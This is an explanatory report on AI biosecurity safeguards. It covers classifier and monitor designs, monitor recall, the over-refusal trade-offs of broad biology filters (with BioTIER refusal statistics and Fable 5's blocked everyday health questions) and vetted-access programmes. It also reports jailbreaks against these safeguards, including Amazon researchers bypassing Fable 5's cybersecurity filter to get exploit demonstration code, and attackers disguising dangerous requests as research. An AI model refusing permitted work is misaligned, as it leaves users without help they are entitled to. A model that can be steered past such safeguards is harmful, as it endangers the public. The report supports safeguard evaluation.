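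Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the compute-intensive version in the second row. Compared with the older design in the first row, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The fall in refusals is smaller than the researchers' comparison of their 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38% suggests. When they measured the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073%. The last version also refused slightly more than the two before it.

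It is harder to tell whether the last version is stronger. At the first version's rate, testers would have found about four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and at the third version's rate about two. They found one, but the difference could easily be luck. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series. The results are good evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute the filter needs without noticeably weakening it, but only modest evidence that the filter is now harder to bypass.

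Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Relying on a reward programme is therefore risky, because whether a jailbreak is found depends partly on who is looking.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI adopted a two-stage design in 2025. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code to complete long tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated this version as having High capability in biology and turned on the safeguards for that level.

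The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. If so, the system passes it to a reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons about the content before judging whether OpenAI's rules allow it.

Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak or a harmful answer, which is harder than detecting whether a conversation is about biology, as OpenAI's first stage does. A question about growing a virus is about biology no matter who asks it or why, so a simple classifier should seldom get that wrong. But OpenAI's slower monitor then has to examine every conversation about biology, including homework questions.

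OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of restricted content it catches. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical commentary on the system card, reports a recall of 84%, so the monitor missed about one restricted case in six. The model's trained refusals prevented bad answers to 88% of the prompts in one test set and 97% in another. These figures come from different sets of prompts, so they cannot be combined into a success rate for the whole system. The commentary adds that sophisticated users may get past the safeguards more often than the test prompts did.

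According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI argues that a monitor that misses one case in six can still help guard against biological weapons, because a successful misuser would probably have to keep asking questions for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice and step in. If each restricted question independently had a 16% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who needed five answers would get all five about once in 10,000 tries.

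That calculation doesn't hold for universal jailbreaks. A method that gets one question past the classifier will probably get the next one past it too, so the chances of catching each question are not independent. Repeated questioning is therefore much more likely to expose someone who is guessing than someone who has found a method that works.

OpenAI has since added a check on the model's internal activity. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the system card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that monitor activations while the model writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the service pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue. Like Anthropic's probe, these classifiers are used to determine when a slower check is needed.

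OpenAI reports that it ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without the production classifiers. The results therefore describe Astra's own refusals, which OpenAI found much harder to overcome than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's methods. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

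Another of OpenAI's tests let an automated attacker converse with Astra, responding to its answers and trying again. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. This standard is much stricter than a success rate for single attempts, because a model that withstands 99% of separate attempts has only about a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row.

### Requests that do not reveal their purpose

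Better training can reduce the number of jailbreaks that work, but it cannot give a classifier information that is not in the text. If the student asking about flu vaccines and someone who means harm type the same question, even a perfect classifier has to treat both people the same way.

Medicine has many such cases. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work would have been, in a sense, a request for help with a poison, and it would have looked like one.

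Anthropic has assessed this problem differently for non-experts and sophisticated attackers. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which was concerned with non-experts, Anthropic thought it unlikely that someone could get significant help by asking about seemingly harmless topics, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. A skilled biologist can think of a plausible reason for nearly any experiment, and in August 2026 Anthropic warned that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

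Some of the missing evidence may be elsewhere in the conversation. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which, typically, no single message shows what the user intends. It runs some of these tests with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The same approach could help with biology, but it shifts the work from judging requests to monitoring people. It also doesn't help with new users or with careful ones who leave no warning signs.

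A developer that relies on a filter alone has to choose between answering ambiguous questions and refusing them for everyone, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

### The hold on new releases

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

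*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. This delay is separate from the pause on releases, which has no fixed length in the passage that CyberScoop quotes. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it ran more tests and strengthened its monitoring.

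Anthropic had faced a similar choice a few months earlier and made the opposite decision. It estimated that making Fable 5's biology filter more precise would delay the release by weeks or months, so it released the model with a very broad filter to let people in other fields use it sooner.

That solution works when a classifier has trouble separating harmless biology from dangerous biology, because the developer can block both. It may be less effective against someone who can get a request past the classifier altogether. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei does not say which weakness led to the pause, or whether it concerned biology, cybersecurity or both. He does describe the standard as rising with a model's abilities, so a filter that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next, even if nobody has found a new way around it.

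## Choosing how much biology to block

A developer whose filter cannot reliably separate harmless biology from dangerous biology has to choose between a broad filter, which blocks medicine and homework along with the hazards, and a narrow one, which misses more hazards. Anthropic kept a very broad filter on Claude Fable 5 for eight weeks after the model launched in June 2026, then switched to a narrower one.

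### The June launch

For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a small range of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it said it doubted that this was still enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at completing real scientific tasks. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told users when this happened.

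Some of the most worrying evidence came from an earlier run of the crop-disease exercise that Anthropic later repeated for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported that two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. The teams wrote their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic still put the model below its CB-2 threshold, but thought it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

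Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. Developers who used Fable through the API had to set up a fallback themselves; otherwise, a blocked request stopped.

According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but that average is a poor measure of how often biologists encountered one. If 2% of sessions involved biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall share without a fallback could still be as high as 98%.

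### What the critics objected to

People repeatedly joked about how much the filter blocked. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users also reported that harmless requests triggered the filter and stopped their sessions mid-task.

An anonymous biologist made a longer case in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June guest post for Cremieux. Fable 5 was offline at the time because the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it. That dispute was about cybersecurity, and Anthropic restored the model after adding new safeguards. The biologist feared that biology would be next and that regulators would take Fable's filter as the standard for every future model.

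The biologist's most practical complaint was that the filter stopped people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The post also suggested that a user with a history of interest in biology might have every question blocked, whatever the subject. This is plausible because text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations.

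A more basic objection was that outsiders could not check the evidence, because Anthropic had justified the filter with tests whose questions and answers it kept private. The biologist instead examined BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available, and reported finding several apparent errors within an hour. For example, one question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but its genes were from mice.

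The biologist admitted that some of these criticisms might be mistaken and that the private tests could be fine. Mistakes in a public test of data analysis are weak evidence about the separate tests of dangerous abilities, and outside groups such as SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics helped build some of those tests. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has good reason not to publish hazardous test questions, but it could show them to more independent reviewers.

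The post also argued that slow experiments limit progress in biology more than a lack of intelligence does, so a cleverer model would not suddenly make catastrophe easy. The laboratory trial with novices partly supports this. But the post says that frontier models could save millions of lives, and if they can speed up medicine that much despite slow experiments, they could presumably speed up a weapons programme as well.

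Anthropic defended the broad filter by saying that a more precise one would have delayed the release. The broad filter left biologists no worse off than a delay would have, because they would have gone without Fable's help either way.

Some critics would have preferred Anthropic to release Fable 5 without delay, with the narrow filter it had used before instead of a broad one. Anthropic had ruled that out because it thought the model was too dangerous, so the disagreement was about the model's risk, which outsiders had little means of judging.

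### The August revision

Anthropic introduced the new classifier on 6 August. The rewritten rules described harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company had commented on them. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable could now help users understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology, and it could give health professionals more help with clinical work.

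Fable continued to send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. The filter blocks harmful and dual-use requests, as well as a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably harmless but resemble dual-use ones. At launch this margin covered most of ordinary biology. In August Anthropic narrowed it but continued to block dual-use work.

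The 85% figure measures the fall in all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, and Anthropic did not say how many there were before or after. It is also an average. Since the new rules mainly reopened everyday health and education questions, a virologist may have noticed little change.

The most important figure Anthropic left out is the share of hazardous requests that the new filter misses. It said only that its checks showed the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which could mean 99% of the time or 90%. Anthropic had published block rates for Claude Opus 4 the year before, so it evidently does not consider all such figures too dangerous to release.

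A developer can cut fallbacks by 85% either by teaching the classifier to tell similar requests apart or by making it less sensitive. Ordinary users would see the same improvement either way, but a less sensitive classifier would also miss more of the dangerous requests, which is why the miss rate matters. Anthropic says that its classifier got better at telling similar requests apart.

### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

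When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it reported that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before. For biology, it announced an access programme for scientists instead. It has not announced a comparable loosening for biology since August.

The restrictions also apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic tells users to expect fallbacks on "a large fraction" of dual-use biology, and now includes drug design among its examples. The company still advises against using Fable for professional biology.

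Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filter. It defends the charge by saying that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives, but it doesn't give the false positive rate. A researcher whose question the filter blocks by mistake therefore pays for both the blocked attempt and the answer from Opus.

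The filter is only useful while the fallback model is clearly weaker, and that gap may be closing. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes results from a test of designing proteins that bind to a target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. On this one task, the newest Opus did better than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users two months earlier. Anthropic still sends Fable's blocked biology questions to the older Opus 5. If later Opus models catch up, Anthropic will have to restrict them too or accept that its filter on Fable achieves less.

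### Why most alarms are false

A more precise filter raises fewer false alarms, but most of its alarms are still false as long as hazardous queries are rare. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe Fable or any other real system.

Suppose a model receives one million biology queries, 10 of which are hazardous, and a filter flags 99% of the hazardous queries and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter will flag about 10 hazardous queries and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 flagged queries will be hazardous.

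Now suppose the developer cuts the false alarms by 85%, leaving about 750. The table shows this improvement twice, first with hazards caught at the same rate as before and then at a lower rate.

| Filter | Hazardous queries caught | Hazardous queries missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 in 506 |
| 85% fewer false alarms, still catches 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 750 | 1 in 77 |
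| 85% fewer false alarms, catches only 90% | 9 | 1 | 750 | 1 in 84 |

The two revised filters would seem the same to users, but the second misses ten times as many hazardous queries. A drop in fallbacks is therefore not enough to determine whether a filter has become safer or more dangerous.

False alarms outnumber real ones because this example has 99,999 harmless queries for each hazardous one, so a tiny error rate on the harmless queries produces far more alarms than the hazardous ones could. Catching every hazardous query would barely help, since it would raise the number of real alarms only from 9.9 to 10.

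For half the alarms to be real, the developer would have to reduce the false alarms to about 10, or one per 100,000 harmless queries. That rate is 500 times lower than the original and would be hard to achieve in biology, where some harmless queries use the same words as hazardous ones.

The rarity of hazardous queries also makes misses hard to count. The original filter lets through one hazardous query in every 10 million queries, so a reviewer reading unflagged queries at random would have to read about 10 million to find one miss. Developers therefore have to estimate the miss rate from test questions, which may not resemble what a real attacker would ask.

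False alarms are more likely to interrupt long tasks. Suppose an agent reads 200 harmless documents and the filter has an independent 0.5% chance of flagging each one. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. Cutting the filter's error rate by 85% lowers that chance to about 14%. The true figures would differ because the filter would tend to treat documents on the same subject alike, but this may help explain why some users saw their sessions stop partway through.

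Even with Opus as a fallback, a false alarm harms some users more than others. If the filter interrupts someone who wants a symptom explained, Opus can probably explain it nearly as well. A scientist designing a drug may lose much more, because a stronger model helps most with the hardest problems. Scientists like this also get most of the false alarms, because their ordinary work most resembles the hazards.

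### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A developer can get a perfect score on a test of dangerous questions by refusing everything. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, published a benchmark in July that also counts refusals of harmless questions. Most of them work at SecureBio. The benchmark has 542 prompts in three sets:

| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
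|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining high-risk pathogens or evading checks on DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

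Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the benchmark only if the reviewers agreed on how to classify it. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill them. They varied the tone, length and level of detail so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Experts with a different view of the risks might have classified some prompts differently.

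Marshall and colleagues put every prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Where the service had not blocked the request itself, three language models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. Because the test represents an ordinary member of the public, a model should refuse both of the first two sets. The researchers ran four of the models again on 2 July, and the results for six of the 52 show how widely the scores varied:

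| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Restricted prompts refused, 2 July | Harmless prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not rerun | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Not rerun | 98–100% |

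Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so under-refusal was much more common than over-refusal. Over-refusal was mainly a problem for Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Most of the harmless prompts that the two strictest models refused were close to a dangerous subject. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

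Google's result suggests that a permissive model can become much safer with little effect on how it handles harmless prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the restricted prompts in July than in its first run, while its score on harmless prompts moved by no more than about two points. In models that are already strict, further gains in safety seem to come with more refusals of harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused 1.5 points more of the restricted prompts than Opus 4.8, but answered at least 10 points fewer of the harmless ones. These are different models, so caution alone may not explain the gap.

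Opus 4.8 was also the first model to receive Fable 5's blocked questions. Its scores suggest that it would usually have refused the plainly dangerous ones, and that it would also have refused some harmless but borderline questions, leaving the user with no answer from either model. Marshall and colleagues do not discuss a score for Fable 5.

The benchmark can also reveal gaps that developers have overlooked. One subject accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. The researchers have not named the subject publicly, for safety reasons. Developers can request access to the benchmark and fix such a gap without making the whole filter stricter.

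Scores can go out of date within weeks. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the restricted prompts fell by 15 points when the researchers retested it, and Grok 4.20's fell by 12. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites such changes as evidence that developers adjust their safeguards after release. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker of the scores, which could give outsiders some information that developers leave out of their announcements.

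BioTIER cannot supply the miss rate that Anthropic left out, because the researchers asked each question directly in a single message and did not try jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English. The harmless set is too small to measure the error rates that matter in a large service. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless queries would flag, on average, fewer than one of the 144 prompts, so BioTIER could easily miss an improvement like the one in the illustration. The set also contains so many borderline questions that it probably exaggerates how often ordinary users are refused.

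The results lend some support to the complaint that strict filters achieve little when other models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. But Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model answered, not how accurate or useful the answer was. Anthropic defends the Fable filter by arguing that Fable can help in ways that other available models cannot. Answers from a weaker model do not refute that, although SecureBio puts the best downloadable models only about four months behind the closed ones.

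By August, Anthropic's policy for Fable roughly resembled the BioTIER scheme, with ordinary biology open to everyone and dual-use research closed to the public. Under both, the right response to a dual-use question depends on who is asking. Anthropic's restricted area appears broader because it includes drug design, while Marshall and colleagues' examples for their middle set mostly concern work with pathogens.

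## Giving vetted researchers wider access

Anthropic sends a virologist's question to a weaker model partly because it does not know who she is. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up programmes that check scientists and the organisations that employ them, then loosen the biology safeguards for those they approve. OpenAI has four overlapping programmes, and Anthropic has one main one.

### Who can apply and what the companies check

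OpenAI mostly approves organisations, so a biologist can't simply sign up on her own. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, select institutions with service agreements can ask their account representative for an application to its most exclusive programme. OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned use of the model. The company links this programme to the safeguards it described for ChatGPT agent in 2025, and admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

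Other organisations can fill in a public form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must show who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply for the organisation. Their research must also fit the organisation's mission. A veterinary school that wants help with animal vaccines should pass that check easily, but an advertising agency would need to explain why it wants help with virology. NTI proposes similar identity checks for biological design tools.

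OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have policies on staff misconduct, ways for people to report concerns, and basic controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews and background checks "where appropriate". Applicants must name someone to watch for such threats and oversee use of the programme.

The long list of acceptable purposes includes vaccine development, genomics, public health, supervised teaching and even the checks an investor makes before buying into a company. However, each customer may do only the work described in its own approved application, which is a much tighter limit if OpenAI can enforce it.

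GPT-Rosalind is a separate model that OpenAI built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for business customers in the United States. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure setting. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

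OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers free access to GPT-Rosalind for selected teams building defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and companies can apply from any country. One of the first teams was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software to screen DNA orders by what a sequence does. OpenAI also gives access to selected public health and biodefence agencies of the US government and its allies, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

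Anthropic took longer to offer biologists a standard way to get wider access. In July 2026 it invited applications for grants of up to $50,000 in Claude credits over six months to study rare genetic diseases, and said that projects blocked by its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions (Anthropic, 2026). By late August it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP).

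Anthropic describes the LSVP as a programme for life sciences professionals and says it vets both individuals and organisations. But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic did not list the checks they had passed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can now apply through the LSVP for Mythos 5.2, the November model, but still describes access as limited to a set of vetted organisations.

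### What approval unlocks

In Anthropic's programme, approval changes some safeguards but not the model, so LSVP members can use Mythos for the professional research that Fable routes to Opus. Anthropic keeps all the other safeguards, so a biologist approved for drug design does not also get help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic notes in a one-line description that the programme also covers Opus and Sonnet. That could matter almost as much as access to Mythos, because Opus 5.5 came close to Mythos 5.2 at designing protein binders. A researcher who could use Opus with looser safeguards might get much of the benefit without using Mythos, the most restricted model.

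Anthropic's published results suggest what members stand to gain. It gave Mythos 5.1 open-source tools for designing proteins, then sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound to their target, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. A laboratory that wanted five working binders would have to test 33 to 50 designs at the typical rate, but only about ten at Mythos 5.1's rate.

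On three of the targets, the designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in public competitions run by Adaptyv Bio. For one of the three, a Nipah virus protein, Anthropic compared its design only with entries aimed at the same part of the protein. A competitor's design for another part bound about as tightly as Anthropic's. The hit rate is probably more useful to a laboratory than binding strength, although it would vary with the target.

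The evidence for GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model, is mixed. OpenAI reports that it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 research tasks in the LABBench2 benchmark, with the biggest improvement in planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind on the RNA task from Dyno Therapeutics that Anthropic later used for Mythos 5.1. GPT-Rosalind's best submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 expert scores for prediction and around the 84th for design. Those were the best of ten attempts, so they overstate how well the model does on a typical attempt. If a single attempt had a 10% chance of reaching a given score, the best of ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance. A scientist would get the same advantage only if she could tell which of the ten answers was best.

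A separate model has one security advantage over a looser filter. Someone who jailbreaks Fable may reach the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users, because Fable and Mythos share a model. Jailbreaking ChatGPT would not give anyone access to GPT-Rosalind. But OpenAI's general models are also very capable at biology, so the separation protects only whatever extra ability Rosalind has. OpenAI also has to keep updating the specialist model, or its general models will overtake it.

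Neither company promises to answer everything. In its Special Access Program, OpenAI allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weaponisation and other acute risks. The BioTIER researchers set nearly the same limits. OpenAI is less specific about its other programmes. In the application form for Trusted Access for Biology Research, for example, it describes in detail who qualifies but not which restrictions it will lift.

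### How long access lasts and what ends it

OpenAI sets no fixed term for Trusted Access for Biology Research. Customers must report any material change to their application while they use the programme, and OpenAI can ask for more documents at any point. Customers have 24 hours to report suspected misuse, a breach of the terms or a break-in to an approved account. Giving false information or failing to correct outdated information counts as a material breach of contract.

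OpenAI can also suspend or terminate a customer who has not breached the terms. It may do this "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, and it owes no refund. It can change the terms by posting a new version online, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone misuses approved credentials and a third party makes a claim, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

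Press accounts of Anthropic's programme describe two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a team and needs renewing every year, while a high-risk grant covers a single project and needs renewing every six months. Anthropic did not set out these terms when it announced the programme alongside Mythos 5.1.

If the accounts are right, the high-risk grant addresses a weakness in open-ended approval. A laboratory may pass a check in January and have different staff, funding and aims by December. Tying a grant to one project also lets reviewers compare the team's requests with the project they approved. The drawbacks are more paperwork for the researchers whose work is already the most heavily regulated, and a risk that access lapses during an experiment.

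| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives | What stays restricted | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Weaponisation and other acute risks | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission includes the proposed research | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work | Work outside the approved application | No fixed term |
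| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide (at first, US business customers) | A specialist life sciences model | Use by anyone the organisation has not approved | Not stated |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide that are building defences | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense | Sponsorship is for defensive work | Not stated |
| Anthropic's LSVP | Life sciences professionals (at first, in selected US organisations) | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Safeguards in other fields, such as cybersecurity | Reportedly a year for a team and six months for a high-risk project |

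### The export controls of June 2026

The US government helps decide who gets access to Mythos. Anthropic says that it worked with the government to develop the biology programme and enrol the first participants, and that it is coordinating with officials to admit more organisations in the US and abroad. It does not say whether officials approve each applicant or only help set the rules.

Earlier in the summer, the government had overridden Anthropic's decisions about access. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, as ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* recounts. The order was an export control, which governments more often apply to weapons and sensitive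 technology.

According to Anthropic, the order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable to do routine defensive work, which its filter had blocked as a precaution.

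On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic says that in the meantime it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although the classifier also interrupts harmless coding more often. According to the company, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic says it also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

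Anthropic does not quote the government's reasons for lifting the order, so outsiders can't tell which of these changes mattered more. If weaker models really could do the same things, blocking the technique on Fable removed little danger, and the promises of cooperation may have mattered more.

OpenAI was also affected. Fortune (2026) reported that, at the administration's request, OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 as a preview to government-approved partners, then make it more widely available in the following weeks.

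The order matters for scientists who might rely on vetted access, even though it had nothing to do with biology. The partners Anthropic itself had chosen for Mythos 5 lost the model along with everyone else. Some US organisations got it back after two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the rest, including its international partners.

A company that had verified every user's nationality could have obeyed the order without shutting down the whole service. That would have helped some laboratories, but in others only some members could have kept using the model, because the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States. An American professor, for example, could have kept access while her Brazilian postdoc lost it.

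### Checking an institution does not check everyone in it

A university with an excellent biosafety office can still employ someone dangerous. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he had died before any trial. The laboratory would presumably have passed any of the checks described here.

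OpenAI makes each institution responsible for its own people. The named overseer, the access reviews and the 24-hour deadline are meant to catch an insider whom OpenAI would never notice from an application form. This is sensible because a laboratory head knows far more about her staff than OpenAI does. But the approach relies largely on applicants describing their own controls accurately. OpenAI can demand evidence, though it does not say how often it does.

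Checking an applicant's purpose is even harder. An applicant can truthfully describe a vaccine project and later use the same access for something else, and the requests may look much alike. When the list of legitimate purposes is long, a careful insider can more easily hide misuse. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor approved users, and Anthropic's reported practice of granting access project by project would narrow what counts as normal use.

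Vetting can still greatly reduce the risk by limiting how many people have access, even if a company learns nothing about their intentions. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would misuse a model's biology skills. A public service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 such people. A programme with 20,000 users would have 0.2 on average, which gives it roughly an 18% chance of including at least one.

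That figure understates the risk for two reasons. Approved users have training, equipment and materials that most of the public lack, so a malicious one could do much more harm. People who want access for bad reasons can also try to get a job at an approved institution, which would make the rate of malicious users higher inside the programme than outside it.

By the same arithmetic, expanding a programme from 20,000 users to a million would raise the expected number of malicious users from 0.2 to 10, unless the checks on each person improved. A company that wants to include more small and foreign laboratories therefore has a reason to check individuals more thoroughly.

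### Decisions without an outside appeal

OpenAI writes the rules for its biology programmes, judges the applications and decides when to revoke access. Its terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research describe no appeal to an independent body, so a scientist who loses access halfway through a project can only ask OpenAI to reconsider.

The company has good reason to act alone at first. If an approved account starts asking for help with a weapon, the company has to be able to suspend it within minutes, and it may not be able to explain why without revealing how it noticed. But these reasons don't justify also giving the company the final decision a month later, when an independent reviewer could examine the evidence in private.

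Companies also have commercial reasons to favour some applicants. The Special Access Program begins with a conversation between an institution and its account representative, which is easier for a large customer than for a small one. A biotechnology firm must describe its planned work to a company that sells AI tools to the firm's competitors. This does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic has treated any applicant unfairly, but an applicant who was refused unfairly would have trouble proving it.

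Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for this kind of access. The partnership behind the LSVP partly does this, but the June order shows that government involvement does not by itself provide a way to appeal. Anthropic itself asked afterwards for a "durable, transparent process" and for regulation that treats all leading developers equally. It was talking about the government's power over companies, but scientists could reasonably ask the companies for the same thing.

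### Small and foreign laboratories

The checks are easiest for organisations that already have a compliance department. A drug company can name a person in charge of insider threats, separate the duties of its administrators and get a lawyer to approve the indemnity. In a four-person laboratory, the professor would be the applicant, the overseer and probably the main user. A scientist who is between jobs or works independently may have no organisation to apply for her.

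Applying takes longer for university researchers. A postdoc usually can't sign a contract for her university, so her application has to go through someone who can. The exception to OpenAI's indemnity clause may help some public universities, but others would have to decide whether one laboratory's project was worth the liability.

Laboratories outside the United States had to wait longer for access. GPT-Rosalind was available mainly to American businesses for its first five months, and Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to US organisations. Infectious disease research often takes place where the diseases occur, so a programme that begins in one rich country leaves out many people with a strong reason to apply.

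Both companies say they intend to widen access, and OpenAI has already done so. It removed the most obvious barrier by opening GPT-Rosalind worldwide, and Rosalind Biodefense removes the cost for some defensive projects. GPT-Rosalind's ordinary price took effect on 5 October, so groups whose work is not defensive now need a budget as well as approval.

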